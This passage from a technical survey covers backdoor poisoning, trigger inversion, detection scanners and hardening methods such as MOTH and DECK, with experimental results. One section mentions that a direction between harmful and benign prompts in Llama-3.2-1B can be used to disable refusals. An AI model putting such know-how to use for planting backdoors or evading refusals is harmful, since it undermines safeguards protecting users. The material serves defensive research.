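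Mustafa and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They tested an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of their loss, and they checked for the usual signs that a defence hides its gradients instead of moving the boundary. One sign is that attacks with many steps do no better than a single step. Their defence did not show this sign. At a limit of 0.02, accuracy was 72.5% under a single gradient step and 39.3% under PGD, which takes many steps. In the later retest, Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was also weaker than the gradient attacks. But their own checks came before AutoAttack, and the model failed against better gradient attacks. APGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss alone reduced accuracy from the reported 32.32% to 8.16%. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2020) use the loss again in a follow-up, where they call it Prototype Conformity Loss.

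Neither Adaptive-Gravity nor GCCS reports a test with AutoAttack, and both sets of results give reason for doubt. In the Adaptive-Gravity experiments, the undefended CIFAR-10 network still classified 74.4% of images correctly under PGD at 0.02, while the corresponding figure from Mustafa and colleagues was 6.6%. Another attack with many small steps left the undefended network at 77.1%, higher than the 74.0% under a single step of the same total size. An attack that barely harms an undefended network is a poor test of a defence, so the 86.2% for Adaptive-Gravity is not reliable evidence of robustness.

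Ali and colleagues conclude from the SPSA test that GCCS also resists attacks without access to the network's gradients. Its accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 21.8% for ordinary training. But SPSA caused far more errors than PGD, even though it should have been the weaker attack because it uses less information and had at most half the limit. The two tests may have used different networks, which could explain some of the difference. Hidden gradients are another likely explanation. If a GCCS network reaches its targets of 70 and 0, the softmax probability of the correct class differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, so PGD on the cross-entropy loss would have almost no gradient to follow.

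More recent work combines separated centres with adversarial training from the start. In *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), the class centres also serve as the weights of the final layer. Only clean images update the centres, while both clean and attacked images train the layers that produce the representations. Using attacked images directly trains the network to keep its representations stable under small pixel changes, which a separation loss on clean images does not do.

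### Nearby centres, separable classes

Two classes can be easy to tell apart even when their centroids are close. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, produced an extreme case in the language model Llama-3.2-1B, where the two classes were harmful and benign requests. They trained the model to lower the Fisher ratio along the line between the class means while keeping its behaviour the same, because an attacker can use that line to disable the model's refusals.

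The representations come from layer 8. Each direction was found using 864 prompts per class and tested on separate prompts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between class means | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the line between the means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
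| AUC along the whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The squared distance between the class means fell about a hundredfold, so the distance fell about tenfold, from 2.25 to 0.22. The classes became indistinguishable along the line between the means, but they were still almost perfectly separable along the whitened direction, which maximises the Fisher ratio, as in the eight-point example.

In a second set of runs, after the standard 150 training steps, the gap between the means had fallen from 2.13 to 0.09, and the standard deviation along the line joining them had risen from 0.39 to 1.33. The Fisher ratio along that line therefore fell from about 15 to about 0.003, but the Mahalanobis distance fell only from 18.63 to 4.67. For two normally distributed classes with the same covariance, the best possible AUC is Φ(D/√2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance. A distance of 4.67 gives an AUC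 of 0.9995, and the measured value was 0.998.

The direction between the means also became less stable. Before training, directions estimated from different sets of 300 prompts were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.99, but after training the average was about 0.8. When the means are close together, random differences between samples affect the direction more.

The Mahalanobis distance detected the remaining separation, but it is harder to estimate than a centroid distance. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 activations per layer, so its covariance matrix has about two million distinct entries, and Brugere and colleagues had only 1,728 prompts to estimate it from. With fewer samples than activations, some direction can separate almost any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The AUC of 0.999 is still good evidence of separation because Brugere and colleagues measured it on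 prompts they had not used to find the direction.

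## Detecting backdoors from unusual separation

An attacker who poisons a training set with a backdoor changes two of the distances described so far. The target class becomes easier to reach from every other class, because adding the trigger to an image is enough to move it there. Some detectors therefore scan a trained model for a class that is unusually easy to reach. The target class also contains both genuine and triggered training images, which can form separate groups inside the network, so other detectors look for a second group among the images under one label.

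### Neural Cleanse's outlier test

Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, start from a simple bound. If an injected trigger of size |T| sends images of every class to label *t*, the smallest trigger that does so cannot be larger than |T|. An attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps |T| small, so

δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all → i) for every other label *i*,

where δ(all → i) is the size of the smallest trigger that moves images of all other classes to label *i*. The scan runs trigger inversion once for each label, then tests whether any of the triggers is abnormally small.

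The test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

1. Find the median of the trigger sizes.
2. Find how far each size is from the median. The median of these differences is the MAD.
3. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826. For normally distributed values, the result equals the standard deviation.
4. Divide each label's difference from the median by this number. If the score is above 2 and the trigger is smaller than the median, flag the label.

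Suppose the trigger sizes for nine labels of a ten-class model are 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and the tenth is 12. The median is 59.5, the MAD is 2.5 and the scaled MAD is 3.71. The tenth label scores 47.5/3.71, or about 12.8, so the test flags it. The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the 12 itself raises the standard deviation to 15.4, which reduces the tenth label's score to 2.8.

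Now suppose the model is clean and the tenth trigger has a size of 50. The median and the MAD are the same as before, so the label scores 9.5/3.71, or about 2.6, and the test flags it too. A trigger only 16% smaller than the median counts as an outlier because the other nine sizes are so similar. The clean CIFAR-10 network that Tao and colleagues measured comes close to a false alarm of this kind. If we apply the test to its average distance to each target class, bird, the easiest class to reach, scores 1.97. (Neural Cleanse itself would search for one trigger per label instead of averaging over pairs.)

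A score above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoored class than the 95% probability *AEGIS* (Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, 2020) gives, because the scan tests every label. If the trigger sizes of clean classes were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to flag. A clean model with ten classes would then have a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and one with 43 classes, as in GTSRB, would have a 63% chance.

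The test can also miss backdoors, because Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are clean. If an attacker gave six of the ten labels a trigger of size 12, the median would be 12 and none of the six would stand out. K-Arm, a later scanner, instead flags a model if it finds a trigger below a fixed size. A limit of 30 would catch triggers of size 12 and ignore those of size 50, however many labels the attacker had used. But choosing the limit requires knowing how small natural triggers can be in models of that kind.

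### False alarms in the TrojAI competition

Cheng and colleagues describe a typical round of the TrojAI contests as testing scanners on a mixture of about 500 clean and 500 poisoned models. To reach the target, a scanner needed a cross-entropy loss below 0.348, which usually meant an accuracy of about 91%. Before each round, the organisers announced the types of trigger used, their possible sizes and where on the image they could appear, information that someone checking a downloaded model would not have.

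Even so, false alarms were common. Tao and colleagues report that clean image classifiers in round 2 had many natural triggers as small as the injected ones, and that many teams mistook clean models for poisoned ones. From round 3 the organisers used adversarial training to suppress natural backdoors, but in round 4 the leading scanner still flagged 32 clean models.

Tao and colleagues hardened those 32 models, which lowered their accuracy by 0.13% on average, and ran the same scanner on the round again. The scanner flagged only six of them and missed no more backdoors than before.

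The six remaining models had some classes that look very alike. In one model, two traffic signs differ only by an arrow in the centre, where the scanner found a trigger made of a few black dots. Hardening raised the distance between these classes from 1,842 to 3,964, equivalent to replacing about 36 by 36 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. This natural trigger was still smaller than the injected trigger that Tao and colleagues compare it with, which had a size of 4,215, so any size limit that flagged the injected trigger would also have flagged this clean model.

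The drop from 32 to 6 is limited evidence about scanning, because Tao and colleagues hardened only models that they knew to be clean. They left the poisoned models unchanged, so hardening could not cause the scanner to miss more of them. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it is clean, and hardening it first could remove the backdoor they are looking for. Tao and colleagues also left out the clean models that had passed the first scan, so the test could not show whether hardening would cause false alarms among them.

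The result supports hardening by publishers. Tao and colleagues propose that a publisher harden a model and list its class distances in the specification. If someone later poisoned a copy, the distances between the affected classes would be much smaller than the published ones, and a user could detect the poisoning without guessing what a normal distance is. This protects against tampering after publication, but not against a publisher who inserts a backdoor and lists false distances.

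Adversarially trained models may also be harder to scan because a small patch can act as a trigger for a class that was not poisoned. Soremekun and colleagues used a robust CIFAR-10 network to paint frog-like features into a square of 12 by 12 pixels, 14% of the image. When added to 100 other images, the square made the robust network classify up to 84% of them as frogs, although frog was not the attacker's target. The square never had this effect on a network with ordinary training. They also report that Neural Cleanse found the poisoned class in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but not in a robust one.

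That comparison covers only one network of each kind and does not use the standard Neural Cleanse search. Soremekun and colleagues ran PGD on 100 images and averaged the L1 size of the changes. This average may be closer to a mean targeted margin than to the size of one shared mask. The TrojAI results are also evidence against the broader conclusion that trigger inversion fails on robust models. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, where many of the image models had adversarial training.

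### Signals other than trigger size

A scanner that looks for patches can miss a filter or a warp, so some detectors make no assumption about the type of trigger. For each class, *MM-BD* (2022) searches for the input that maximises the output margin, which is that class's lead over all the others. This input need not look like a real image. Poisoning tends to teach a network to respond very strongly to the trigger, so the target class can reach a larger margin than the rest. The detector flags a class whose maximum margin is abnormally large.

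This search needs no clean images, and it works whether the trigger redirects images from one class or many. Output margins depend on the scale of the scores, but this matters little here because the method compares classes within the same network. Like Neural Cleanse, the method is less reliable when the attacker has targeted most of the classes, because the outlier test then has few untargeted classes for comparison.

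DFTND, another detector, compares the two measures of separation directly. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) explain the idea in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*. In a clean model, the smallest changes that move different images to one class usually differ from each other and from a universal perturbation. In a backdoored model, all of these changes can use the same shortcut, so they become similar. The detector therefore looks for a class whose sample margins and class distance both result from the same shortcut.

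BEAGLE, a method by Cheng and colleagues, learns from previously caught attacks. It separates each triggered image into a clean image and a trigger, works out what the triggers have in common, and builds a scanner for that type of attack. With ten triggered images per attack, the scanners classified 88% to 98% of models correctly on five types of attack, including four on which Neural Cleanse had largely failed. Testing other models on images stamped with the recovered triggers was only 55% to 83% accurate, because the same type of attack uses different patterns in different models. BEAGLE cannot help against a type of attack that nobody has yet observed.

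The TrojAI programme also funded research on weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it on any input. According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar models. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion needed much more computation but remained more effective as models grew. Neither approach transferred easily, and adapting a working image detector to language took substantial work.

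Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers. A trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, in which case there may be no fixed sequence of tokens to find.

Image classifiers have a similar problem with semantic backdoors, which respond to a natural feature, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes. There may be no small pattern that works on every image, so the distance between classes need not shrink. Berta and colleagues found that general-purpose detectors do poorly on semantic backdoors, and they point out that TrojAI's collection of models contains none.

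One method lets an authority test a company that offers to train models. The authority orders a model from the company, trains fewer than 30 clean and poisoned reference models on the same data, and measures how much the company's model differs from the clean ones. This often separated clean and poisoned models completely. It works best if the authority asks for adversarial training. But it requires the full training set and the exact training recipe, which the user of a downloaded model rarely has.

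### Two groups under one label

A company that trains its own model on data from elsewhere can inspect the training images as well as the model. Researchers have several ways to look for poisoned images among those with the same label, usually by examining the activations the images produce in the last hidden layer.

Activation clustering splits the representations of each class into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that places two centres to minimise the total squared distance from each sample to its nearest centre. A clean class usually splits into two groups of similar size. If one group is much smaller, the method treats it as poisoned.

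Spectral signatures, a method by Tran and colleagues, finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most. It then removes the samples furthest from the class mean along that direction. The user has to supply an upper limit on the share of poisoned images.

An example shows why both methods struggle when few images are poisoned. Suppose the genuine images of a class have a standard deviation of 3 along their widest direction and 1 along another. The poisoned images have the same spread, but their centre is 10 units away along the second direction.

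- K-means reduces the squared distances more by cutting the genuine images in half than by separating the poisoned ones, unless the poisoned share is above about 6%.
- If the poisoned share is α, the variance along the second direction is 1 + 100α(1 − α). This exceeds the variance of 9 along the widest direction only if α is above about 9%, so below that share spectral signatures would examine the wrong direction.

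Whitening the layer removes this obstacle. Once the genuine images are spread equally in every direction, even a small poisoned group makes the second direction the widest. SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, whitens the layer using estimates of the mean and covariance that a few poisoned samples cannot distort much.

SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, treats each representation as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose, and assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. It estimates that distribution from clean images, then tests whether two identities fit a class's representations much better than one. If so, it splits the class along the direction with the highest Fisher ratio. The assumption can fail when the trigger differs from image to image, because the poisoned images then vary differently from genuine ones.

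### Testing a group by its centroid

A class can form several groups without any poisoning. Photographs of dogs might split into close-ups and full-body shots, for example. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, therefore test what each group does to the classifier. Their method, CCA-UD, examines each class in five steps:

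1. Compute the representations of all training images with that label, and compress them to two dimensions.
2. Find dense groups with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself and can handle groups of very different sizes.
3. Return to the full representations, and subtract the centroid of a few clean images of the class from the centroid of each group.
4. Add this difference to the representations of clean images from the other classes.
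5. If most of them now receive the label under inspection, mark the group as poisoned.

If the group is poisoned, the difference between the centroids contains the network's response to the trigger. Applying that difference in the hidden layer is in effect applying the trigger, and step 5 measures its success rate. The difference for a genuine group reflects ordinary variation within the class and should change few labels.

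Guo and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST networks that they had poisoned with a 3-by-3-pixel square. The table shows the AUC, which here is the probability that a poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a clean one. The Beatrix detector looks for unusual combinations of activations.

| Poisoned share of the target class | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
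| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.810 | 0.934 | 0.949 |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Activation clustering is barely better than guessing at 2.5%, as the example above suggests. At 55%, both it and SCAn are almost completely wrong because they treat the smaller group as the poisoned one. Activation clustering is also difficult to use in practice. At 35.9%, its AUC was 0.998, but it found none of the poisoned images with the threshold that Guo and colleagues had set on clean images.

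How well these methods work also depends on the size and type of network. Guo and colleagues tested a clothing classifier with 9,216 activations in the layer they examined. Beatrix's AUC fell to 0.519, while CCA-UD's reached 0.997. The researchers left out SCAn because it took more than seven days.

CCA-UD's threshold wrongly flags about 5% of genuine images, and when poison is rare, these can outnumber the poisoned images it finds. At a poisoned share of 2.5%, the target class has about 6,000 genuine images and 154 poisoned ones. CCA-UD found 90.8% of the poisoned images, or about 140, and flagged about 300 genuine ones. The same 5% rate across the other nine classes adds roughly 2,700 genuine images. Losing 3,000 of 60,000 training images does little damage, so the method is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it gives weaker evidence of whether anyone has poisoned the dataset.

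### Finding the groups without the poisoned images

A user who receives a finished model usually has no access to the poisoned images, so AEGIS, which Soremekun and colleagues propose for adversarially trained models, generates substitutes. In such models, a strong PGD attack towards a class tends to produce images that people recognise as that class. If the class is the target of a backdoor, some of the generated images show the trigger instead.

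AEGIS starts from 500 random training images for each class, changes them until the model assigns them strongly to that class, and compares their representations with those of the clean training images. It then reduces the representations to a few dimensions and counts the groups they form. A clean class has two groups, the training images and the generated ones, because the generated images exaggerate the features of the class. A target class has at least three, because some generated images show genuine features of the class and others show triggers.

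Soremekun and colleagues poisoned two robust networks on each of three datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. All six target classes had three or four groups, and every other class had exactly two. They report detection in 70 of 72 cases, with 2 false positives in 648. These counts come from testing the same six models under different detector settings. This is good evidence that the detector is not sensitive to its settings, but six models with simple square triggers are a small test of the method.

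### When the groups overlap

Some attackers design their poisoned data so that poisoned and genuine images of the target class do not form separate groups in the network. Defenders have responded by changing how they train the network they inspect, so that the two groups separate again.

Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, do this with label smoothing, which replaces a fully certain label with a slightly uncertain one. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the label of a cat image becomes 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class. They show that this is equivalent to adding to the ordinary loss the penalty

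(α/K) Σ (f_y(x) − f_k(x)), summed over all *K* classes,

where α is the smoothing rate and f_y is the score of the labelled class. The penalty pulls the representations of one class in a common direction, with a strength proportional to α. If poisoned and genuine images have different smoothing rates, the penalty therefore pulls them apart.

The defender does not know which images are poisoned, so LS2 sets each image's rate by how quickly the network learns it. It averages the image's output margin over the first epochs (ten for CIFAR-10) and gives images with larger averages a higher rate, up to 0.2. Peng and colleagues found that the network usually learns poisoned images with false labels more slowly than genuine images, but learns poisoned images faster in one clean-label attack. Either difference is enough to separate poisoned images from genuine ones.

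The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that four existing defences removed under Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks designed to avoid a split.

| Defence | Adap-Blend, ordinary training | Adap-Blend, LS2 | Adap-Patch, ordinary training | Adap-Patch, LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.7% | 72.7% | 5.3% | 63.3% |
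| SCAn | 11.3% | 72.7% | 6.0% | 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 80.0% |

Removing about 80% of the poisoned images with SPECTRE and LS2 cut the attack success rate from 71.9% to 2.4% for Adap-Blend and from 78.8% to 2.5% for Adap-Patch. LS2 hardly improved activation clustering, because K-means still had trouble with a very small group. Even with LS2, activation clustering and spectral signatures still failed against an older attack that blends a faint picture into the image. The removal rates count only poisoned images, so they don't show how many genuine images each defence discarded.

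*LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) detects backdoors using the visible details that triggered images share. It finds ten corners in each image, compares the small areas around them, and counts how many match between two images. If a pair is more similar than any pair of clean images from different classes, an extra term in the training loss pulls the two images' representations together, which gathers the triggered images into their own group. The method then fits a normal distribution to a few clean images of each class and flags training images that lie far outside it.

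On CIFAR-10, LFPD found every poisoned image under Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and a third attack of this kind, TaCT, with false positive rates of at most 0.3%. CCA-UD found none of them, and Beatrix found at most 0.4%. These are best-case figures for all the methods, because the team chose each threshold to maximise the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, which requires knowing which images are poisoned. LFPD also needs triggers with details that its corner search can match. A smooth warp that barely changes the image would probably have far fewer of these details.

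## Training models to increase the distance between classes

Unlike detection, which leaves a vulnerable model unchanged, hardening trains the model further until an attacker needs a larger trigger. It can work on both natural and injected backdoors, because the defender does not have to show that anyone tampered with the model. Tao and colleagues designed one such method, model orthogonalization (MOTH), to increase the class distances they had defined. The name refers to their view that the best decision boundary is perpendicular to the line between two class centres.

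### The steps of model orthogonalization

MOTH searches for a small trigger that makes the model misclassify images of one class as another, stamps it on images and trains the model to classify them correctly. Once the model stops responding to that trigger, the next search has to find a different one, which is usually larger.

1. Warm up. For each class *t*, search for one trigger that moves images of all other classes to *t*. For each source class *s*, record how far the loss fell during the search, averaged over ten images.
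2. Choose a pair of classes. With probability 0.3, pick one at random; otherwise, pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Search for two triggers at once, one for each direction.
4. Stamp the triggers on images of the two classes, and update the model's weights using the correct labels.
5. Record the new distances, update the scores and return to step 2. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

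A large fall in loss in step 1 means that *s* started far from *t*, so Tao and colleagues expect that the distance between them can increase further. The warm-up takes one search per class, so the 43 traffic signs of GTSRB require 43 searches instead of the 1,806 needed to cover every ordered pair.

The rule in step 2 is called epsilon-greedy: it usually takes the option that looks best, but sometimes tries another in case the scores are misleading. The scores start from the warm-up losses and shift gradually, over 1,000 rounds, to the progress made in training:

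v = Σ (1/2)^(q−i) × (dᵢ − dᵢ₋₁)/dᵢ₋₁, summed from i = 1 to q.

Here dᵢ is the distance measured the *i*-th time the scheduler chose the pair, and *q* is the number of times it has chosen the pair so far. If a distance grew from 40 to 50 and then to 55, the relative gains are 0.25 and 0.10, and the score is 0.125 + 0.10 = 0.225. On CIFAR-10, the distance from bird to horse grew from 37 to 61 in 38 rounds and then levelled off, while the distance between deer and horse barely grew. The scheduler is designed to choose pairs like bird and horse, and only while the distance is still growing.

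A search from a random start usually takes several hundred steps. MOTH therefore starts from an earlier trigger for the same pair, which typically still works on 40% to 60% of the new images. Because this trigger already partly works, MOTH raises the weight on trigger size, λ, from 0.001 to 0.2 to make the trigger smaller. If the search finds no working trigger, MOTH lowers λ again for the next round.

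### Why one direction at a time fails

Training on triggers from class *a* to class *b* enlarges the region that the model assigns to *a*. This pushes the decision boundary towards *b*, which makes it easier to move images from *b* to *a*. Training on triggers from *b* to *a* in a later round pushes the boundary back.

Tao and colleagues observed this oscillation between the plane and deer classes. When they trained one direction at a time, the distance from plane to deer fell between rounds 250 and 400 while the distance from deer to plane kept growing. When they trained both directions together, both distances grew steadily. Opposite pushes on the boundary largely cancel when they occur in the same batch, so training has to reduce the loss by changing the boundary's angle or shape.

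They also credit the joint search in step 3, arguing that the loss from both directions constrains each trigger. In their algorithm, however, each trigger appears only on images of its own source class, so its gradient should not depend on the other trigger. The benefit more likely comes from step 4, where the model trains on both triggers.

### Distance, accuracy and time

Tao and colleagues compared MOTH with five other ways of retraining a model:

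- Neural Cleanse repair stamps one recovered trigger on 20% of the available training images and retrains the model on them with correct labels.
- Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to match the copy's internal features.
- Universal perturbation training uses one faint change for many images.
- Universal trigger training uses triggers that move all classes to one label.
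- Pairwise training is MOTH without the scheduler, and gives every pair 100 rounds.

The table shows results for a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. Universal perturbation training starts from scratch, while the other methods start from the ordinary model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Minutes | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 57 | 53.49 |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 89.95% | 85 | 60.57 |
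| NAD | 91.09% | 3 | 55.80 |
| Universal perturbations | 90.04% | 243 | 96.00 |
| Universal triggers | 90.57% | 65 | 93.54 |
| Pairwise | 88.78% | 120 | 111.09 |
| MOTH | 90.34% | 30 | 109.70 |

MOTH doubled the average distance between classes and reduced accuracy by 1.18 points, taking about half as long as the original training. Pairwise training reached a similar distance but took four times as long and reduced accuracy by 2.74 points.

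The paper gives several different averages for the improvement. In its tables, the distance between a pair of classes rose by an average of 119.87% over nine ordinarily trained networks and 52.87% over nine adversarially trained ones. The abstract's figure of 177.63% is the average over these 18 networks and 30 TrojAI models; the distances for the TrojAI models alone rose by an average of 232.39%. The conclusion gives 149.9%, which matches none of these figures.

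With many classes, the scheduler saves far more time but can leave the distances shorter than pairwise training does. On GTSRB, pairwise training took 1,684 minutes and raised the average distance from 56.93 to 167.42. MOTH took 74 minutes and raised it to only 117.30. Neither method lost any clean accuracy, so MOTH could probably have increased the distance further with more time.

Tao and colleagues ran an ablation on the same ResNet20, removing one component of the method at a time to find out what each contributes.

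| Version | Clean accuracy | Minutes | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOTH | 90.34% | 30 | 109.70 |
| One direction at a time | 90.69% | 35 | 94.16 |
| No trigger reuse or change in λ | 90.65% | 45 | 103.45 |
| Warm-up on every pair | 90.44% | 52 | 105.28 |
| No scheduler | 88.78% | 120 | 111.09 |

Training both directions together made the largest difference to distance, and the other components mainly saved time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the versions lost different amounts of accuracy, and one that lost less may have had more room to increase its distance. The differences in distance of about 4 for the warm-up and 6 for trigger reuse are also close to the measurement's standard deviation of 4.56 on an ordinary ResNet20.

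On a Network in Network model, MOTH raised the distance between the average pair of classes by 108% as measured by Neural Cleanse and by 290% as measured by ABS, the other inversion method. The ABS result is evidence that the model learned more than how to resist Neural Cleanse's search, which was a concern because MOTH trains on the same kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse uses to measure the distance.

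The triggers that still work after hardening also look different. For a hardened ImageNet model, some of the triggers that caused other images to be classified as birds contained the whole body of a bird. A person would notice such a trigger, and classifying the resulting image as a bird is hardly a mistake.

### Removing injected backdoors

An injected backdoor brings two classes close together, so hardening every pair of classes should remove it even if the defender doesn't know which two the attacker chose. Tao and colleagues tested this on 59 poisoned models from round 4 of the TrojAI contests. Each trigger was a polygon stamped on a traffic sign and worked on only one class. Trigger sizes ranged from 903 to 6,021. The defender had 5% of the original training data.

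MOTH removed all 59 backdoors and cut the average attack success rate from almost 100% to about 1%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on average. The best of three rival methods left an average success rate of 26.75%. Neural Cleanse repair removed only seven of the backdoors and cut the success rate of four more to below 25%. It searches for a trigger only once, and the smallest trigger it finds may be a natural one rather than the attacker's. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images also worked on only seven models, probably because the attacker's training data already included clean images alongside the poisoned ones.

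The low success rates show that the attacker's own triggers stopped working, but other triggers might still activate the same backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tests this on a simpler repair method. It generates alternative triggers for a poisoned model, fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images stamped with them, and then searches for triggers again. On CIFAR-10, success rates after this repair were still above 95% for three of the four attacks, including simple patches. MOTH repeats its search hundreds of times instead of once, which may explain its better results, but Tao and colleagues tested the repaired models only with the original triggers.

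*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) trains the model on a distribution of triggers. It adds three terms to the ordinary loss on clean data, which penalise differences between the model's predictions with and without a trigger, differences between its internal representations with and without a trigger, and large changes to its weights. This is stricter than MOTH, which requires only the correct label, but it depends on the chosen distribution including triggers like the attacker's. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) connects backdoor removal to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new.

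MOTH's results were weaker on composite backdoors, whose triggers combine features of ordinary classes.

| Dataset | Success before | After NAD | After MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.51% | 97.10% | 17.60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.20% | 92.10% | 38.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.60% | 46.80% | 44.50% |
| SVHN | 89.24% | 66.15% | 37.00% |

This is probably because MOTH trains on small fixed patches, which have little in common with a mixture of ordinary features. It did better on triggers that imitate a reflection in glass, cutting their average success rate to 8.98%.

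### A distance for colour filters

The size of a patch's mask is the number of pixels the patch replaces, which is a poor measure for a trigger that changes every pixel. A filter that slightly warms a photograph's colours and one that turns it deep orange both alter nearly every pixel, so counting altered pixels would give them about the same size.

For colour filters, Tao and colleagues replaced the patch formula with one that resets the brightness and contrast of each colour channel:

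x′ = ((x − μₓ)/σₓ) · σ + μ.

μₓ and σₓ are the mean and standard deviation of the image's own pixel values, and μ and σ are the values set by the trigger. The search minimises

L(M(x′), b) + λ( |μ − μ̄| + |σ − σ̄| ),

where μ̄ and σ̄ are averages over the set of images. The expression in brackets is the new distance. Suppose the average image has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the red channel, and the trigger sets them to 0.6 and 0.1. The trigger's size in that channel is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. In an average image, a red value of 0.3 becomes 0.5 and a value of 0.7 stays the same.

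Tao and colleagues treat this as another case of their original definition, but it measures something slightly different. If μ = μ̄ and σ = σ̄, the trigger's size is zero, even though the trigger still brightens every dark image and darkens every bright one.

The new distance nevertheless worked well for hardening. On 28 TrojAI models with filter backdoors, the patch version of MOTH cut the attack success rate to below 3.1% for 23 models, but the rate remained substantial for the other five. The filter version cut it to nearly zero for 27 models and to around 10% for the other one.

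### DECK's feature-space distance

Tao and colleagues designed *DECK* for a wider range of whole-image triggers, including filters, warps, faint stripes and artistic styles. A normalisation layer first resets the image's colour channels with the formula above. An encoder taken from an existing ImageNet network then turns the image into a grid of features, and a trainable transformation layer alters these features before they reach the decoder.

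The transformation layer divides the grid into regions and applies a separate convolution to each:

rᵢⱼ = Uᵢⱼ ⊗ aᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ contains the features of one region, Uᵢⱼ is the set of weights learned for it, and ⊗ is convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. In a simplified case with one small region and no non-linear functions, the change to the first pixel is

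δ₀ = (u₀ − 1)x₀ + u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃,

so it depends on that pixel and its neighbours. If u₀ = 1 and the other weights are zero, nothing changes, and if u₀ = 1.2, the pixel becomes 20% brighter. Separate regions allow one trigger to turn the centre of an image dark orange and its edges a lighter colour, as a filter called Toaster does. A single convolution for the whole image could not do this.

At some layers, the encoder keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, so the decoder has to fill in the discarded values. Existing decoders use zeros or copies, which ties neighbouring values together in a fixed way. DECK uses random values from a normal distribution. Tao and colleagues trained this decoder once, on ImageNet, and used it for every model they hardened.

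To find a trigger, DECK minimises

L_CE + α( 0.001 L_content + 100 L_SSIM + 0.05 L_smooth + L_norm ).

The first term is low when the model gives the altered image the target label. The others keep the image's features, its visible structure, the smoothness of its pixels and its colour statistics close to normal. During the search, DECK adjusts α to balance the attack against the image's appearance. The class distance is the mean squared difference between the encoder's features before and after the change,

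(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²,

averaged over the images. Hardening then proceeds as in MOTH, with the new triggers in place of patches.

Across five normally trained CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, DECK raised the average feature distance from 26.24 to 44.64 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.44 points. MOTH left this distance almost unchanged, at 25.32. DECK also raised the separate distance based on colour filters on both networks tested, from 39.04 to 58.14 on CIFAR-10 and from 23.30 to 41.72 on SVHN, so the improvement extends beyond triggers made by DECK's own decoder.

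Tao and colleagues also used DECK to remove six types of injected whole-image backdoor from 50 models, again with 5% of the training data. DECK reduced the average attack success rate from 99.06% to 1.94%, while the best of seven other methods reduced it to 14.58%. Thirty-four of the models had filter backdoors, and for these DECK reduced the average to 0.55%. The table covers the other 16 models.

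| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 86.42% | 97.16% |
| Fine-tuning | 84.77% | 67.13% |
| Pruning of suspect neurons (ANP) | 82.14% | 45.96% |
| Retraining on ABS triggers | 84.10% | 41.38% |
| MOTH | 84.00% | 31.68% |
| NAD | 83.60% | 31.03% |
| DECK | 84.59% | 4.90% |

DECK was least effective against DFST, an attack that uses a generative network to give images a style such as a sunrise. On one CIFAR-10 model, 14.22% of these triggered images still received the attacker's label after hardening.

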